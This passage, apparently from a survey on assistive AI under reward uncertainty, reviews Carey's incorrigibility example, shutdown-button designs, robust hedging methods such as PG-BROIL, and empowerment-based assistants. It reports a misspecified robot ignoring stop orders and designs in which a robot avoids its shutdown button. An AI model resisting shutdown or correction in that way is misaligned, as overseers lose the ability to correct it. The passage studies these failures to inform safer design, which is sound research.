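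Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this reason can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ (2 or −50). In one robot in ten, a programmer's sign error changes the risky action's value to 2 + 52θ (2 or 54).

The faulty robot prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. It therefore ignores an order to stop, which carries information only about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which subtracts 2.5 points from the average. The other cases add at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever she does. Carey then considers several ways of adding a shutdown button.

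| Design | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the button | Negative |
| The button always works | 0.9 |
| … but the robot can avoid the place where it works | Negative |
| … and the robot gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because correct robots shut down too |
| … and shutting down earns what the robot expected from continuing | Positive if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, negative if it gains a little |

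The figure of 0.9 comes from recommending the safe action and then pressing the button if the robot heads for the risky one. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify separately, and that the rest of the robot should have no incentive to remove or avoid it.

His numbers are invented, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it would occur. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites the argument as evidence that uncertainty about the reward must be specified appropriately. But appropriate uncertainty isn't always enough. The literal block-building robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* had both shapes on its list, and the person still couldn't correct it.

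One safeguard is to have the robot test its model before relying on it. Under a proposal by Milli and colleagues, which Carey discusses, the robot follows a person's orders for a fixed number of steps and checks whether it could have predicted them. If not, it defers to the person from then on. Carey objects that the check uses the same faulty model. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as "a", it will predict the person's orders perfectly and then keep choosing the bad action.

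The check would catch the sign error, though. The faulty robot expects the person to order the risky action, so repeated orders to take the safe one would contradict its model. The outcome then depends on how the robot responds. Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask, or that an assistive robot could discard a correction it can't explain and carry on. In Carey's example, carrying on means taking the risky action, so a robot that detects a missing hypothesis also needs a safe default.

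### Hedging across possible rewards

A designer who distrusts the prior can train the robot to do acceptably under every listed reward, instead of well on average. A *maxmin* policy is one whose reward under its worst θ is as high as possible. In the breakfast week, the plan for an even prior earns 4.06 with either kind of person, while serving tea every day earns 5 with people who prefer tea and 0 with the others. The maxmin robot therefore uses the first plan, even if it believes that 90% of people prefer tea.

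Maxmin can give too much weight to someone who gains little whatever the robot does. Suppose one person values tea at 0.1 and coffee at 0.2, while another values tea at 1 and coffee at 0.3. A robot using maxmin serves coffee, because the lowest value for coffee is 0.2 and the lowest for tea is 0.1. *Minimax regret* instead minimises the largest loss relative to each person's best action. A robot using it serves tea, which loses at most 0.1, whereas coffee can lose 0.7.

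Both rules ignore the probabilities of the rewards. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that maxmin can be overly pessimistic, and propose an algorithm called PG-BROIL that keeps the probabilities. It maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\theta[v(\pi, \theta)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[v(\pi, \theta)]$$

where $v(\pi, \theta)$ is the policy's expected return under θ. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the belief. With α at 0.9 and a belief of 0.9 in tea, the worst tenth consists of coffee-lovers. Serving tea all week has a mean of 4.5 and a CVaR of 0, while the more careful plan has 4.06 for both. Serving tea scores higher only if λ is above about 0.90.

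*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced this objective for small problems with known dynamics, where it outperformed maxmin and risk-neutral methods overall. PG-BROIL extends it to policy gradients. It runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward and identifies the rewards under which the policy does badly. In the gradient, it multiplies the weight of each of those rewards by $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$ and the weight of the others by $\lambda$. Scoring the trajectories under every reward takes extra computation but no extra interaction.

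In one test, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border area. It learned from only three comparisons between human demonstrations, which left many possible rewards. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border. Bayesian REX, which maximises the average reward under a posterior inferred in the same way, collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. In another test, a simulated arm had to reach a target, and sometimes the way was blocked by a region it never entered in the demonstrations. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps in that region, compared with 13.5 for Bayesian REX, though results varied widely between episodes.

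These comparisons are good evidence for hedging, because Bayesian REX differs mainly in its objective. But the result on the rubbish task uses the best-performing λ, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't identify this way. Training can also become unstable when λ is near zero. In a navigation test, λ = 0 gave a worse average and CVaR than λ = 0.2.

The arm avoided the region because its candidate rewards included a feature for that region, with weights from −1 to 1. Hedging helps when the true reward is among the candidates, but a robot that considers only tea and coffee won't serve cocoa to someone who wants it.

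### Helping without inferring a reward

Some researchers avoid the problem by not listing possible rewards. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) presents a shared-autonomy "copilot" that adjusts a person's commands. It learns from human feedback by deep reinforcement learning, with few assumptions about how that person behaves. In a lunar-landing game, the copilot and a simulated pilot with delayed reactions did better together than either did alone.

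Reddy also tested the copilot with people playing the game and landing a real quadcopter. Unassisted pilots gave the quadcopter commands at a steady rate. Pilots with the copilot first turned the camera towards the object they wanted to view, then let the copilot do most of the flying to the landing pad. The robot didn't need a complete list of the objects people might want to view, because the pilots aimed the camera themselves. But learning from feedback requires someone to judge the results, whereas the simulators in earlier sections score the robot automatically.

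Another approach is to give the person more options, whatever her goal is. Her *empowerment* is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states she can reach. If she can stay in a room or leave by one open door, she can reach two states, which is 1 bit. Opening two more doors to different rooms raises this to four states, or 2 bits. *AvE* (2020) trains assistants to increase an approximation of empowerment that takes less compute. The paper reports what may be the first successful use of empowerment to assist real people. The method can help when a wrong model of the person makes goal inference fail, but it doesn't outperform an assistant that knows the goal.

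*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops a version for larger problems, called ESR. It measures *effective empowerment*, which depends on what the person actually does:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)$$

Here $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state, and $I$ is the mutual information between it and her current action. ESR trains two predictors of future states, only one of which takes her action as input. The assistant gets a reward when that predictor gives $s^+$ a higher probability than the other does.

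The tests in Overcooked, the cooking game, used a simulated person who imitates human players. The table shows average rewards.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in all three kitchens. But the reward-inference method did no better than random help in two of them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ESR would do against a well-designed belief tracker. In a grid world where the assistant moves obstacles, ESR matched AvE with two obstacles and did much better with more. The paper didn't test ESR with real people.

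The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. One assumption is that the possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states, so the guarantee depends on a prior over rewards even though the algorithm doesn't use one. The guarantee covers only the average. Effective empowerment is also low when the person being helped is predictable. If she goes left or right equally often and ends up in different places, her choice carries 1 bit of information. If she goes left 90% of the time, it carries 0.47 bits, and if she always goes left, it carries none, even if going left is what she wants.

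Giving a person more options can also conflict with their goal. The paper's example is a couple who have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might hinder them from having a child. Someone who wants tea every morning may prefer a robot that makes tea over one that sets out every drink and waits.

The designer also has to decide whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can help its user while taking control away from a bystander. In its example, the bystander's actions lead to different outcomes when the assistant is absent, but to the same outcome when it is helping the user.
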